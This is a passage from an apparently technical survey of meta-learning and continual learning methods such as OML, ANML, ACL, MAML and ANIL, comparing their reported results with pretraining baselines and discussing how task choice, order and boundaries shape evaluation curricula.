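1. The top layers learn from a stream of images, one image at a time and one character after another. The encoder does not change.
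2. The outer loop measures the loss on images drawn from the whole problem, so it counts both failure to learn and interference with other characters.
3. The outer loop adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss and then starts another stream.

At meta-test, the encoder stays fixed and only the top layers learn. Running the outer loop through all 1,000 steps of an Omniglot stream would have taken too much computation, so Javed and White calculated gradients through five steps at a time.

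On the sequence of 50 characters, OML reached 64.7% accuracy, using plain online updates and no stored images. A fixed encoder from ordinary pretraining reached 21.2%. When the images came in shuffled order, OML reached 75.1%, so learning the characters in sequence still lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Adding a replay method to OML brought it to 76.0%.

There is good evidence that OML's advantage came from including the sequence in meta-training, rather than from better features in general. Javed and White trained another encoder to adapt quickly to small batches of images, without the stream. The two encoders did equally well when later training used shuffled images, but OML did better when the characters came in sequence.

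OML's encoder activated 3.8% of its features for a typical image, compared with 38% for the pretrained encoder, and every feature was active for at least one image. An update for one character therefore changed few of the weights that other characters used. The outer loop produced these sparse features even though its objective did not directly reward sparsity.

### ANML and learned gating

Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) developed a related method, ANML, in *Learning to Continually Learn*. A second network takes each image as input and produces a number between 0 and 1 for every feature in the main network. Multiplying a feature by a number near 0 silences it and prevents the current image from changing the weights that depend on it. Different characters can therefore use and train different parts of the network.

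ANML's inner loop trains the network on only 20 images of a single character. The network is then tested on those images and on 64 others drawn from all the meta-training characters. The outer loop uses the 64 images to measure how much training on the new character damaged the network's earlier learning, without running a long sequence.

At meta-test, the network learned 600 new characters one after another, with one pass through 15 images of each. Only its final layer changed. The table shows accuracy on other images of all 600 characters. Random guessing would score less than 0.2%.

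| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OML | 18.2% |
| OML, changing only the final layer | 44.2% |
| ANML | 63.8% |
| ANML, with the images in shuffled order | 71% |

ANML's sequential score was only about 7 percentage points below its shuffled score, so it avoided most of the forgetting. The comparison with OML is less reliable, because Irie and colleagues report that OML matched ANML after Javed and White fixed a serious bug in their code. The results support meta-training for retention, but they do not show that gating is better than a fixed encoder.

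### Meta-learned continual learning algorithms

OML and ANML still use gradient descent to learn each new task. In Irie and colleagues' method, Automated Continual Learning (ACL), the network learns a replacement for it. Some of its layers contain a weight matrix W that changes itself with every labelled image it reads:

W ← W + η(v − v̄)kᵀ

The matrix W produces the pattern k, the new value v to store for that pattern, and the learning rate η, so an engineer has no learning rate to tune at meta-test. W currently stores the value v̄ for k, and the update replaces part of v̄ with v. Meta-training sets W's initial values, which determine all its later changes.

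The outer loop has to reward retention explicitly. Let θ_A be the network's state after it reads task A, and θ_AB its state after it reads A and then B. ACL minimises

L(θ_A, Q_A) + L(θ_AB, Q_B) + L(θ_AB, Q_A)

where Q_A and Q_B are the query sets. The third term penalises forgetting A. It also rewards any improvement on A that comes from learning B.

Irie and colleagues tested networks meta-trained with and without this term on five MNIST digits, followed by five classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After the networks learned the photographs, accuracy on the digits fell from 71.1% to 43.7% without the term, but rose from 75.4% to 81.5% with it.

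They also used Split-MNIST, the benchmark of five digit pairs. In one version, every pair uses the same two labels, so the system effectively has to distinguish even digits from odd ones. In the other, it has to identify which of the ten digits it is shown. None of the methods below stores old images. Joint training on all the digits scores nearly 100% on both versions.

| Method | Even or odd | Which of ten digits |
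|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| EWC | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| OML, with settings tuned for the test | 73.6% | 34.2% |
| GeMCL | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| ACL, meta-trained on five-task sequences | 84.5% | 84.3% |

A system that remembered only the last pair would score about 20% on the ten-digit version, so EWC protected almost none of what it had learned earlier. GeMCL, another meta-trained method, keeps a separate statistical model of each class. It does well on the ten-digit version but was not designed for shared labels. ACL did best on both versions, although Irie and colleagues chose its final version using held-out MNIST images. When they used CIFAR-10 images instead, its even-or-odd score was 75.2%.

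### Meta-learning from a stream of tasks

In the methods above, meta-training ends before the test sequence begins. *Online Meta-Learning* (Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced Follow the Meta-Leader (FTML), an algorithm that instead updates MAML's starting weights as each new task arrives.

They measure success by regret. Let θ₀ₜ be the starting weights that the system has when task t arrives. After T tasks,

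regret = Σₜ L(A(θ₀ₜ, Sₜ), Qₜ) − min over θ₀ of Σₜ L(A(θ₀, Sₜ), Qₜ)

The first sum is the system's total loss after adapting to each task. The second is the total loss, also after adapting to each task, from the best single set of starting weights, chosen with knowledge of all the tasks.

Finn and colleagues proved that FTML's regret after T tasks grows no faster than log T, up to a constant. If regret were exactly the natural logarithm of T, it would be 2.3 after 10 tasks and 6.9 after 1,000, so the average per task would fall from 0.23 to 0.007. The proof assumes that each task's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. *No-regret Non-convex Online Meta-Learning* (2019) extends the framework to non-convex losses by using a more local measure of regret. Low regret also doesn't guarantee good performance, because even the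 best single starting point may not suit all the tasks.

Finn and colleagues tested FTML with neural networks on 56 tasks, which they made from MNIST by varying the digits' background colour, size and rotation. FTML needed fewer images to reach 90% accuracy as the sequence went on. It learned faster than a network that trained on all earlier data in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the current task, so the improvement did not come only from having more data. Another experiment used 90 tasks that involved locating objects in images, and FTML learned many of them from just 10 examples.

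Because FTML keeps all its past data, these experiments are evidence of faster learning on new tasks but not of retention, as Finn and colleagues acknowledge.

### OSAKA and the return of old tasks

In *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)*, Caccia, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) proposed a setting in which old tasks return. A system is pretrained and then faces a stream that mixes familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with no signal when the task changes. At each step it makes predictions, receives the correct answers and can then update itself. Its score is its average accuracy over the whole stream, so forgetting a task lowers the score only slightly if the system relearns the task quickly when it returns.

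Continual-MAML uses starting weights from MAML and a working copy that adapts to the current task. At each step, it compares the working copy with a fresh copy adapted from the starting weights. If the fresh copy does much better on the latest data, the task has probably changed, so the system switches to the fresh copy. It also updates the starting weights with data from the task that just ended, especially if that task was difficult.

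In one experiment, the systems trained on an alphabet and were then tested on a stream of 10,000 steps that included a new alphabet and a new kind of problem, naming the font of a familiar letter. All tasks had four classes, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy when tasks averaged about 50 steps. ANIL is a version of MAML that adapts only the final layer.

| Method | Familiar alphabet | New alphabet | Fonts | Whole stream |
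|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online training, no pretraining | 63.7% | 59.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |
| ANIL | 91.3% | 59.0% | 33.2% | 69.4% |
| MAML | 90.3% | 65.7% | 37.9% | 71.2% |
| Continual-MAML | 93.4% | 86.7% | 72.0% | 86.3% |

ANIL and MAML did well on the familiar alphabet but poorly on fonts, even though the font task used the same images. Features that identify a letter regardless of its font don't help much in identifying the font. Neither method updated its starting weights after pretraining, so neither could correct this. A version of Continual-MAML that updated the starting weights but lacked the other improvements scored 78.4% overall. Much of the full method's remaining gain came from adapting for longer within each task.

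Continual-MAML was not always best. On Tiered-ImageNet, a set of photographs, MAML scored 60.4% and the full version of Continual-MAML scored 53.4% when tasks lasted about 10 steps. When tasks change that often, a system has less time to benefit from longer adaptation.

### Longer and less familiar sequences

The main objection to meta-training for retention is that a system may learn to handle only the kind of sequence it was meta-trained on. The clearest evidence comes from Irie and colleagues, who meta-trained ACL on sequences of five tasks and then tested it on longer sequences of two-class Omniglot tasks. Accuracy was 92.3% with five tasks, 82.0% with 10 and 67.6% with 20, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this fall may reflect a harder problem, since with 20 tasks the network has to sort 40 characters under two shared labels. Training a network on the same characters in shuffled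 order would show how much of the fall this explains.

ANML is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Its inner loop covered one character, yet it learned 600 in sequence with a fairly small drop in performance compared with shuffled training. One likely reason is that ANML meta-learns features and gates but leaves the later learning to gradient descent, which works the same way at any length. ACL meta-learns the update itself, so a long sequence can take it into states it never reached in meta-training. However, Beaulieu and colleagues helped ANML by choosing a new learning rate for each sequence length, and in open-ended use the length would not be known in advance.

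Longer sequences can also harm the learning of new tasks more than the retention of old ones. Irie and colleagues gave a sequence of four five-class tasks to a network meta-trained on sequences of three.

| Task, in order | Accuracy when learned alone | Accuracy after all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 0–4 | 89.7% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| MNIST digits 5–9 | 76.1% | 45.4% |
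| Fashion-MNIST | 59.2% | 30.1% |

The network retained most of its ability on the first two tasks, but its accuracy on the last one was little better than chance. Testing only the early tasks would not have revealed this failure. Sequence length was not the only cause, because accuracy on the third task was already down to 44.3% after three tasks, the same number of tasks as in meta-training.

Even extra examples can lower a system's score. One version of ACL, meta-trained with five images per class, scored 74.6% on the ten-digit version of Split-MNIST, but only 65.5% when it received 15 images per class at the test.

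Systems can also struggle with unfamiliar kinds of content. Further meta-training on Omniglot, with MNIST used to choose the final version, raised ACL's even-or-odd score from 72.2% to 84.3%. The same training lowered its score on a similar test with CIFAR-10 photographs from 65.3% to 55.8%, where guessing scores 50%. Including photographs in the further meta-training raised the CIFAR-10 score to 66–69%, so more varied meta-training helps.

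ACL still performed poorly when Irie and colleagues put it on top of a large pretrained image network. It scored 68.3% on five two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, well below the 84–87% that methods designed for pretrained networks had achieved on the harder, full-sized version. It scored only 67.6% on the fifth task even when it learned that task alone, so some of the shortfall came from poor learning rather than forgetting.

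Dohare and colleagues observed loss of plasticity over thousands of tasks, far more than any of these experiments used. ANML comes closest with 600 characters, but it updated only its final layer while learning them. A final layer on fixed features is a linear model, and linear models do not seem to lose plasticity. The fixed encoder may therefore avoid the problem, but its features cannot change when the tasks do.

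## Testing whether fast adaptation comes from meta-learning or from reused features

OML and ANML keep their encoders fixed at meta-test, so their main advantage on a new character is a good set of features. MAML's inner loop can change every weight, but a MAML-trained network may still do well mainly because its features already suit the new task.

An evaluator needs to find out what changes while the system learns a task, and whether meta-training achieved anything that ordinary training on the same data would not have. These questions need separate controls, because the features a system reuses almost unchanged may still have come from meta-training.

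### Freezing the body

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) divided MAML's network into a head, the final layer that turns features into class scores, and a body, which is everything before it. The head has to change from task to task because each task assigns its classes to the outputs afresh. For example, the third output may stand for frogs in one task and boats in the next. It was not yet known how much the body changes.

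"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" tested a network with four convolutional layers, meta-trained on MiniImageNet in the usual way. At meta-test, the inner loop was prevented from changing some or all of those layers. Each task had five classes, so guessing would score 20%. With one labelled image per class (1-shot), accuracy was 46.9% when every layer could adapt and 46.3% when only the final classification layer (the head) could. With five images per class (5-shot), it was 63.1% and 61.0%. Adapting the head alone gave about 95% of the 5-shot improvement over guessing. The 2-point gap in the 5-shot results is larger than the variation between training runs, so adapting the convolutional layers helped slightly.

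Freezing the body tests whether it needs to change, but not how much it changes when it isn't frozen. To measure this, Raghu and colleagues recorded each layer's activations on the same images before and after the inner loop. They compared the two recordings using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted combinations of units in each recording that rise and fall together. A score of 1 means the layer carries the same information as before, possibly mixed differently across its units, and 0 means the recordings have nothing in common. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. Centered kernel alignment, another similarity measure, gave the same pattern. This pattern was already present a third of the way through meta-training.

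A large drop after freezing would have been harder to interpret. MAML trained this network by updating every layer in the inner loop, so it might do badly with a frozen body even if a network trained differently could adapt by updating only its head. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") addresses this by restricting the inner loop to the head during meta-training as well. NIL ("no inner loop") simplifies this further by taking an ANIL-trained network and discarding the head at meta-test. It then compares the features of each query image with those of the labelled images and gives more weight to the labels of the closest matches.

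| Method | MiniImageNet, 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML, body frozen at meta-test | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |

ANIL also matched or beat MAML on Omniglot and on three reinforcement learning problems, and it ran about four times as fast at meta-test. Adapting the body therefore added little to MAML's performance on these benchmarks.

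NIL's results do not show that meta-training was unnecessary. Raghu and colleagues also trained the same kind of network in several other ways, then applied NIL's comparison to each network's features.

| How the body was trained | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary classification of all the training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| No training (random weights) | 32.9% | 43.2% |
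| All the tasks at once, with one shared head | 26.5% | 34.2% |

MAML's features were the best by 7 to 9 points. ANIL also keeps an inner loop and an outer objective that rewards learning from a support set, so it is meta-learning under Hospedales and colleagues' definition. Freezing the body shows how a system adapts but not where its features came from.

### Ordinary pretraining with a simple classifier

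The second control replaces meta-training with ordinary classification training. An engineer pools the meta-training classes into one large classification problem, trains a network on it, freezes the layers below the classifier, and fits a new classifier to each test task's support set. If this network does as well as the meta-learner, the meta-learner's benchmark score isn't evidence that training on episodes helped.

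Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran this comparison in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, using the same four-layer network for every method. Their baseline fits a linear classifier to the frozen features. A variant, Baseline++, classifies by the angle between an image's features and a learned vector for each class, which encourages images of the same class to have similar features. Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks are meta-learning methods that compare query images with the support set.

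| Method | MiniImageNet, 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Baseline++ | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% |
| Prototypical Networks | 44.4% | 64.2% |
| Relation Networks | 49.3% | 66.6% |

With five images per class, the plain baseline matched MAML, and Baseline++ matched the best of the meta-learners. Earlier studies had understated how well pretraining works because they left out data augmentation. When Chen and colleagues also left it out, the baseline's 5-shot score fell by 8 points to 54.5%. A poorly built baseline can therefore give meta-learning an apparent advantage of that size.

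*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a larger network, ResNet-12, with logistic regression as the classifier. This baseline scored 62.0% with one image per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a strong meta-learner with the same network design, scored 62.6% and 78.6%. Training a second copy of the network to imitate the first raised the baseline's scores to 64.8% and 82.1%, but MetaOptNet did not get this extra step. The paper also lists MAML at 63.1% with five images per class, but that figure comes from a much smaller network, so the 16-point gap between MAML and the baseline is weak evidence about meta-learning.

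Pretraining did even better when the test images came from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues trained a deeper network on MiniImageNet and tested it on bird species, with five images of each. The plain baseline scored 65.6%, Prototypical Networks 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. But the baseline's new classifier trained for 100 steps, while MAML took only a few. MAML improved significantly when it also took 100 steps, so much of the gap came from stopping early.

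### Matching the way the systems adapt

These results seem to conflict with the finding that MAML's features are better than those from ordinary classification. One likely reason is that Raghu and colleagues evaluated the features by comparing them directly, while Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on them. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) show how much the choice of adaptation method can matter. They adapted each of three versions of one network to 5-shot MiniImageNet tasks in two ways.

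| Starting weights | Five MAML steps | New logistic regression head, body frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.2% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 25.1% | 60.1% |
| MAML | 62.4% | 59.7% |

Meta-training appears to add 37 points when both networks adapt with MAML's steps, but nothing when both use logistic regression. The pretrained network's 25.1% with MAML's steps is not a fair measure of pretraining. Its original head had 64 outputs instead of five, so Miranda and colleagues attached MAML's head, which had not been trained on the pretrained features, and five steps did not correct the mismatch. When each network uses the adaptation method that suits it, the meta-trained network reaches 62.4% and the pretrained one 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

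The two networks can be equally accurate and still work differently. Miranda and colleagues compared them layer by layer and found that their bodies computed quite different features, although their final predictions were close. Equal accuracy shows only that a network can pass this benchmark without practice on episodes.

### Measuring how alike the tasks are

The ties may reflect the benchmark more than the methods. In every MiniImageNet task, a system sorts photographs into five everyday categories from the same collection. If one set of features works for all of these tasks, learning how to adapt will help little, and a system with good features will score well however it got them.

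To test this idea, Miranda and colleagues defined a diversity coefficient. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose one "probe" network and keep its body fixed throughout.
2. For each task, fit a new head to the probe and compute the Fisher information of each weight, the same measure of importance that EWC uses. The resulting list of numbers, F, serves as the task's fingerprint.
3. Average the cosine distance between fingerprints over many pairs of tasks:

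diversity = average over pairs of tasks i and j of [1 − Fᵢ·Fⱼ / (‖Fᵢ‖ ‖Fⱼ‖)]

Suppose the probe has only two weights. Tasks with fingerprints (4, 1) and (4, 2) depend mostly on the same weight, and the distance between them is 0.02. For (4, 1) and (1, 4) the distance is 0.53.

MiniImageNet's diversity coefficient was 0.117 with a pretrained ResNet-18 as the probe and 0.062 with an untrained ResNet-34. Miranda and colleagues call both values low on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021) used an earlier definition, which compared a network's activations on different tasks, and gave MiniImageNet a diversity of zero. An evaluator can compare coefficients between benchmarks only if the formula and the probe are the same.

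The 2022 study covered two low-diversity image benchmarks, and MAML and pretraining were about equal on both, with one exception that favoured MAML. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, extended the comparison to 21 benchmarks. They gave both methods the same network and optimiser and trained both until they stopped improving. They reported the difference as an effect size, Cohen's d:

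d = (mean accuracy of pretraining − mean accuracy of MAML) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies across test tasks. A result counted as a win if d was larger than one percentage point divided by this standard deviation. Since d is also divided by the standard deviation, a win means that the two means differed by more than one percentage point.

They drew the line between low and high diversity at 0.146, near the average. Most of the high-diversity benchmarks were mixtures of several datasets.

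| | Pretraining wins | MAML wins | No difference | Average d where one method won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 in favour of pretraining |
| High diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.105 in favour of MAML |

The abstract presents this as a reversal, with pretraining better on average at low diversity and MAML better at high diversity. Both average differences are small. In most of the experiments, one percentage point of accuracy corresponded to a d of about 0.06, so MAML's average advantage of 0.105 is less than 2 points. That average excludes the 18 ties, and including them lowers it to about 0.03.

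Several of the wins could also be due to chance. If each method were tested on its own random sample of 300 tasks, the effect size d would have to reach about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level, and only 6 of MAML's 18 high-diversity wins are that large. Miranda and colleagues chose effect sizes because trivial differences become significant in large samples. But with 300 to 500 tasks, their one-point rule is often more lenient than a significance test.

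At low diversity, the average difference between pretraining and MAML is near zero, but the differences on individual datasets can be large. Pretraining did better by 1.24 standard deviations on a dataset of textures, and MAML did better by 1.04 on a dataset of birds. These datasets have almost the same diversity coefficient (0.129 and 0.120), so something other than diversity explains which method did better.

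The 2022 study had found the opposite trend in an artificial setting, where systems had to identify which bell-shaped distribution a number came from. As the distributions moved further apart and diversity rose, pretraining began to outperform meta-learning. The coefficient can therefore help identify benchmarks whose tasks are so alike that the two methods were likely to perform equally well, but it does not yet reliably predict when meta-learning will help.

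### When changing the body helps

Feature reuse may also be a tendency of MAML rather than a limit on meta-learning in general. *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reversed ANIL by freezing the head in the inner loop and updating only the body. The inner loop then cannot move the class boundaries, so it has to move the features to the right side of them. The table shows accuracy with five images per class.

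| Meta-training data | Test data | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet | MiniImageNet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| Cars | Cars | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| Cars | MiniImageNet | 30.6% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| Birds | Cars | 41.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% |

To confirm that BOIL adapts through its body, Oh and colleagues removed the head and classified images by comparing their features with the average features of each class. On MiniImageNet, accuracy with BOIL's features rose from 32.0% before the inner loop to 64.6% after it, while accuracy with MAML's stayed at about 64.5%. BOIL's features therefore become useful because its body changes during the task. Nearly all of this change happens in the last convolutional layer. The earlier layers, which respond to things like colours and lines, change little.

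BOIL's higher scores are less conclusive than this before-and-after test. Oh and colleagues allowed a single inner step and note that their settings suited BOIL, although they report that BOIL still scored higher when they tuned each method separately. One step may be too little to train a head well. With its head removed, ANIL scored 66.1% on MiniImageNet, almost the same as BOIL's 66.5%, so most of BOIL's lead over ANIL came from ANIL's poor head rather than from better features. An evaluator who sees gains as large as those on cars should run the same check before attributing them to the body.

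Devos and Dandi (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn*, tested the idea with a method that trains starting weights to adapt first to a new family of tasks, such as an unfamiliar alphabet, and then to one task within it. Reviewers approved the plan before Devos and Dandi ran the main experiments, which made it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards. On unfamiliar Omniglot alphabets, with one image per character, the version that changed only the body scored 97.3%, compared with 92.7% for the version that changed only the head.

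Devos and Dandi conclude that rapid learning matters more than feature reuse. But plain MAML scored 98.0% on the same test, so the extra level of learning did not help. On photographs, with one image per class, the two versions scored within the margin of error of each other and well below plain MAML. The method adapted better than its meta-learning baseline on sequences of sine waves, where it could train on an unlimited supply of task families. Devos and Dandi suspect 20 training families of photographs were too few.

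### Large pretrained networks

Useful changes in a network's body don't prove meta-learning either. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) combined many training methods with eight ways of adapting. They tested the combinations on varied image datasets, leaving out ImageNet, which many of the networks had trained on. The table shows average accuracy on tasks with five classes and five images per class. DINO learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP learned from 400 million images with accompanying text.

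| Training | Network | Logistic regression, body frozen | Every layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML on MiniImageNet | ResNet-12 | 60.0% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary classification on MiniImageNet | ResNet-12 | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| DINO on ImageNet | ViT-B | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| CLIP | ViT-B | 83.2% | 90.3% |

Letting the body change raised CLIP's score by 7 points, although CLIP was never trained on few-shot tasks. The result of the freezing control also depends heavily on the test. Freezing the body lowered MAML's score by 2 points or less on MiniImageNet, where the training and test images come from one collection, but by 13 points on this test.

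MAML gained more from full fine-tuning than ordinary classification did, as one would expect if it had prepared the network for gradient descent. It still scored lower than classification, even though its fine-tuned score benefits from statistics taken from the test images. The ranking of the training methods stayed the same, within the margin of error, whichever adaptation method followed. If meta-training tuned a network to one way of learning, the network should rank higher when it learns that way, but it didn't in these experiments.

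Meta-training might instead reduce the number of gradient steps needed to adapt. MAML's one clear advantage in the comparison of starting weights came with five steps, whereas Luo and colleagues describe fine-tuning as extremely slow. An evaluator who cares about speed should therefore compare the systems at several step counts and give the pretrained network a head suited to its features.

There is less evidence from direct comparisons of this kind for language models. In 2023, Miranda and colleagues made one comparison of MAML with ordinary pretraining on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found no difference. Evaluators can rarely repeat a current model's pretraining, but they can compare two kinds of further training that start from the same model. Lin and colleagues did this in the ORBIT experiments, using a model trained on single attempts as the control for one trained across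 attempts. A comparison with only the model before further training could not have separated the effect of practice at learning across attempts from that of extra practice at games.

Freezing the weights can't test how a system adapts in context, because its weights never change during a task. For systems that read a support set, Raghu and colleagues suggest comparing two versions of the network instead. One version processes each labelled example separately and then compares it with the query, which is pure feature reuse. The other processes the examples together, so each can affect how the network represents the rest. For Matching Networks, an early few-shot method, the joint version scored 44.2% on 1-shot MiniImageNet and the separate version scored 41.2%. Most of that system's ability therefore came from features it already had, though MiniImageNet's tasks are similar, so it had little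 need for anything else.

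## Choosing and ordering tasks for an evaluation curriculum

The choice of tasks limits what an evaluation can show. MiniImageNet, for example, barely separates a meta-learner from a well-pretrained network. The designer of an evaluation curriculum makes six choices, and each favours some learners over others.

| Choice | One option | Favours | Alternative | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to hold out | New examples of practised tasks | Multi-task and transfer learners | New tasks or new families of task | Meta-learners on new tasks; on new families, learners with a general method to fall back on |
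| How tasks relate | Separate draws from one distribution | Meta-learners | Later tasks build on earlier ones | Lifelong learners |
| Order | Each task resembles the one before | Learners that reuse skills and protect old ones | Neighbouring tasks differ | Plain sequential training, in many cases |
| Boundaries | Announced | Meta-learners that need a reset; methods like EWC | Hidden | Replay, and learners that detect change |
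| Old tasks | Only in a final test | Learners that retain without practice | Return during the sequence | Learners that relearn quickly |
| Training phase | Separate | Meta-learners | None | Lifelong learners |

### What to hold out

*Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, includes tests that differ in what they hold out. In ML1, the system practises one task with 50 combinations of object and goal positions, then is tested on 50 new combinations. In ML10 and ML45, it practises 10 or 45 tasks, then is tested on five new ones. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives an example in which the arm has to open a drawer after practising only how to close one. MT10 and MT50 hold out no tasks.

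According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the multi-task and meta-learning tests both use average success rate as their metric. A score of 70% on MT50 would mean that a system had mastered most of the tasks it practised, while the same score on ML45 would mean that it could usually learn a new one. A system that memorised a separate policy for each task could do well on MT50 and fail ML45 completely. Even ML45 uses the same arm for every task, so its scores are little evidence of how a system would handle a different family of tasks.

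### How order changes the result

A learner can score very differently on the same tasks if their order changes. Suppose a model has two weights, plotted as a point on a plane. Any point on line A solves task A, and likewise for lines B and C. The lines lie at angles of 0°, 30° and 60° and cross at one point, which solves all three tasks. Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point on its line, and the loss on a task is the squared distance to its line. After learning A, the weights are 1 unit from the crossing point.

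| Order | Final distance from the crossing point | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.56 |
| A, C, B | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Each step multiplies the distance to the crossing point by the cosine of the angle between the old line and the new one, so a large angle brings the weights much closer to a solution for all the tasks. The better order also finishes on B, which lies between the other two, so the final weights are not far from any of the lines.

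In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) derived two rules for linear models: consecutive tasks should differ, and the sequence should run from the least typical task to the most typical. For a chain of five tasks, each resembling the next, training from one end to the other was among the worst orders. The worst order left about seven times as much error as the best. Both rules also improved average accuracy when small neural networks learned image-classification tasks. In one simulation, an order that was ahead at first had fallen behind by about the fourth task, so a shorter test would have favoured the wrong order.

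These rules have exceptions. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025), Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues found that choosing the most dissimilar task next usually beat a random order. But they also constructed task collections on which this strategy fails catastrophically unless tasks can repeat. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives an error bound that favours spacing similar tasks apart under some conditions and clustering them under others.

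A curriculum in which each task builds on the last closely resembles the chain of tasks that performed so badly in Li and Hiratani's analysis. It gives a system the best opportunity to reuse skills, but it may also make plain gradient descent appear to forget more than it would in another order. Testing several orders shows how much the result depends on the sequence. When some tasks must come first, an evaluator can still shuffle the problems within each stage.

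### Boundaries and returning tasks

*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the vast majority of continual-learning algorithms assume clear task boundaries. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) explains that methods like EWC take a snapshot of the network when a task ends, while distillation methods, which train a network to imitate an earlier version of itself, need task boundaries to determine when to replace that version.

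Replay can work without task boundaries if it uses reservoir sampling. Once a buffer with room for m examples is full, it stores the nth example with probability m/n, replacing a randomly chosen old one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, whichever task it came from.

Meta-learners often depend on task boundaries too, since a system like RL² has to clear its memory between tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes streams that change gradually, which have no right moment to clear it. For example, Armenian letters might slowly replace Georgian ones over a thousand drawings.

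An evaluation can tell a system that the task has changed without telling it what the new task is. If no task ever repeats, the system can still identify each one by counting the changes. If tasks can repeat, for example if the Georgian alphabet can return after the Armenian one, the count no longer identifies the task.

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) notes that academic tests usually present each task once, although old material often returns in practice. This affects scores because the lack of repetition itself causes a lot of forgetting, as *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) finds. A system that forgets badly in such a test might do well in a job where old tasks come up every week. Test designers can easily reintroduce earlier classes into a stream, according to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026).

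Returning to an earlier task can show whether an agent remembers it or relearns it quickly. In a poker task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), the agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed strategies. One opponent, which calls every bet, plays hands 1 to 20. An aggressive opponent replaces it for hands 21 to 50, and it returns for hands 51 to 60. An agent that exploits it from hand 51 has retained what it learned. An agent that starts badly but recovers faster than it first learned has forgotten the strategy and relearned it quickly. A single average over those ten hands would mix retention with relearning, as OSAKA's whole-stream score does. If old tasks neither return nor appear in a final test, forgetting them does not lower a system's score.

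### Training and tuning before the test

A meta-learner needs a training phase before its test. A lifelong learner may not need one, but its designers still have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the strength of EWC's penalty. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes that researchers often choose these settings by running the whole sequence several times and comparing the results on every task. This breaks the rule that the system is given each task once, in order.

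*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) splits the stream in two. Researchers may tune the system using as many passes through the first part as they like, but the system gets only one pass through the second. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) recommends a stricter separation in which the tuning and test sequences come from different datasets. An engineer who tunes on practice sequences acts as a slow outer loop, so the final test should use new sequences for the same reason that a meta-test uses new tasks.

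### CommAI and a continuous flow of tasks

In *CommAI* (2017), Baroni, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook proposed a test with no separate training phase. It would measure progress towards general AI by how well a system masters "a continuous flow of new tasks". The system should need little data for each new task, and the tasks should be related, so that the system can store solutions to small problems and recombine them to solve larger ones.

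They called this learning to learn and distinguished it from the more limited ability to learn new classes within one task from a few examples. By that standard, a program that learns Georgian letters from five drawings each is only extending a task it already knows. To show learning to learn, it would have to use what it knows about letters in a different kind of problem.

Their example tasks, CommAI-mini, use short strings of letters. The environment might describe a pattern as "AB or CD" and ask whether ABAB fits it, which it does. The tasks come in five sets:

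1. The pattern repeats a single block of letters, such as AB.
2. It allows any of several blocks, joined by "or".
3. It requires all of several blocks, joined by "and".
4. It excludes some blocks, using "not".
5. The system has to produce a matching string instead of checking one.

The second set requires the same skills as the first, plus remembering several blocks at once. The letters change from one problem to the next, so memorising answers is useless. The order within each set is random. The system receives and sends one bit at a time, and has to learn which groups of bits form a character.

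### Gradual learning in the General AI Challenge

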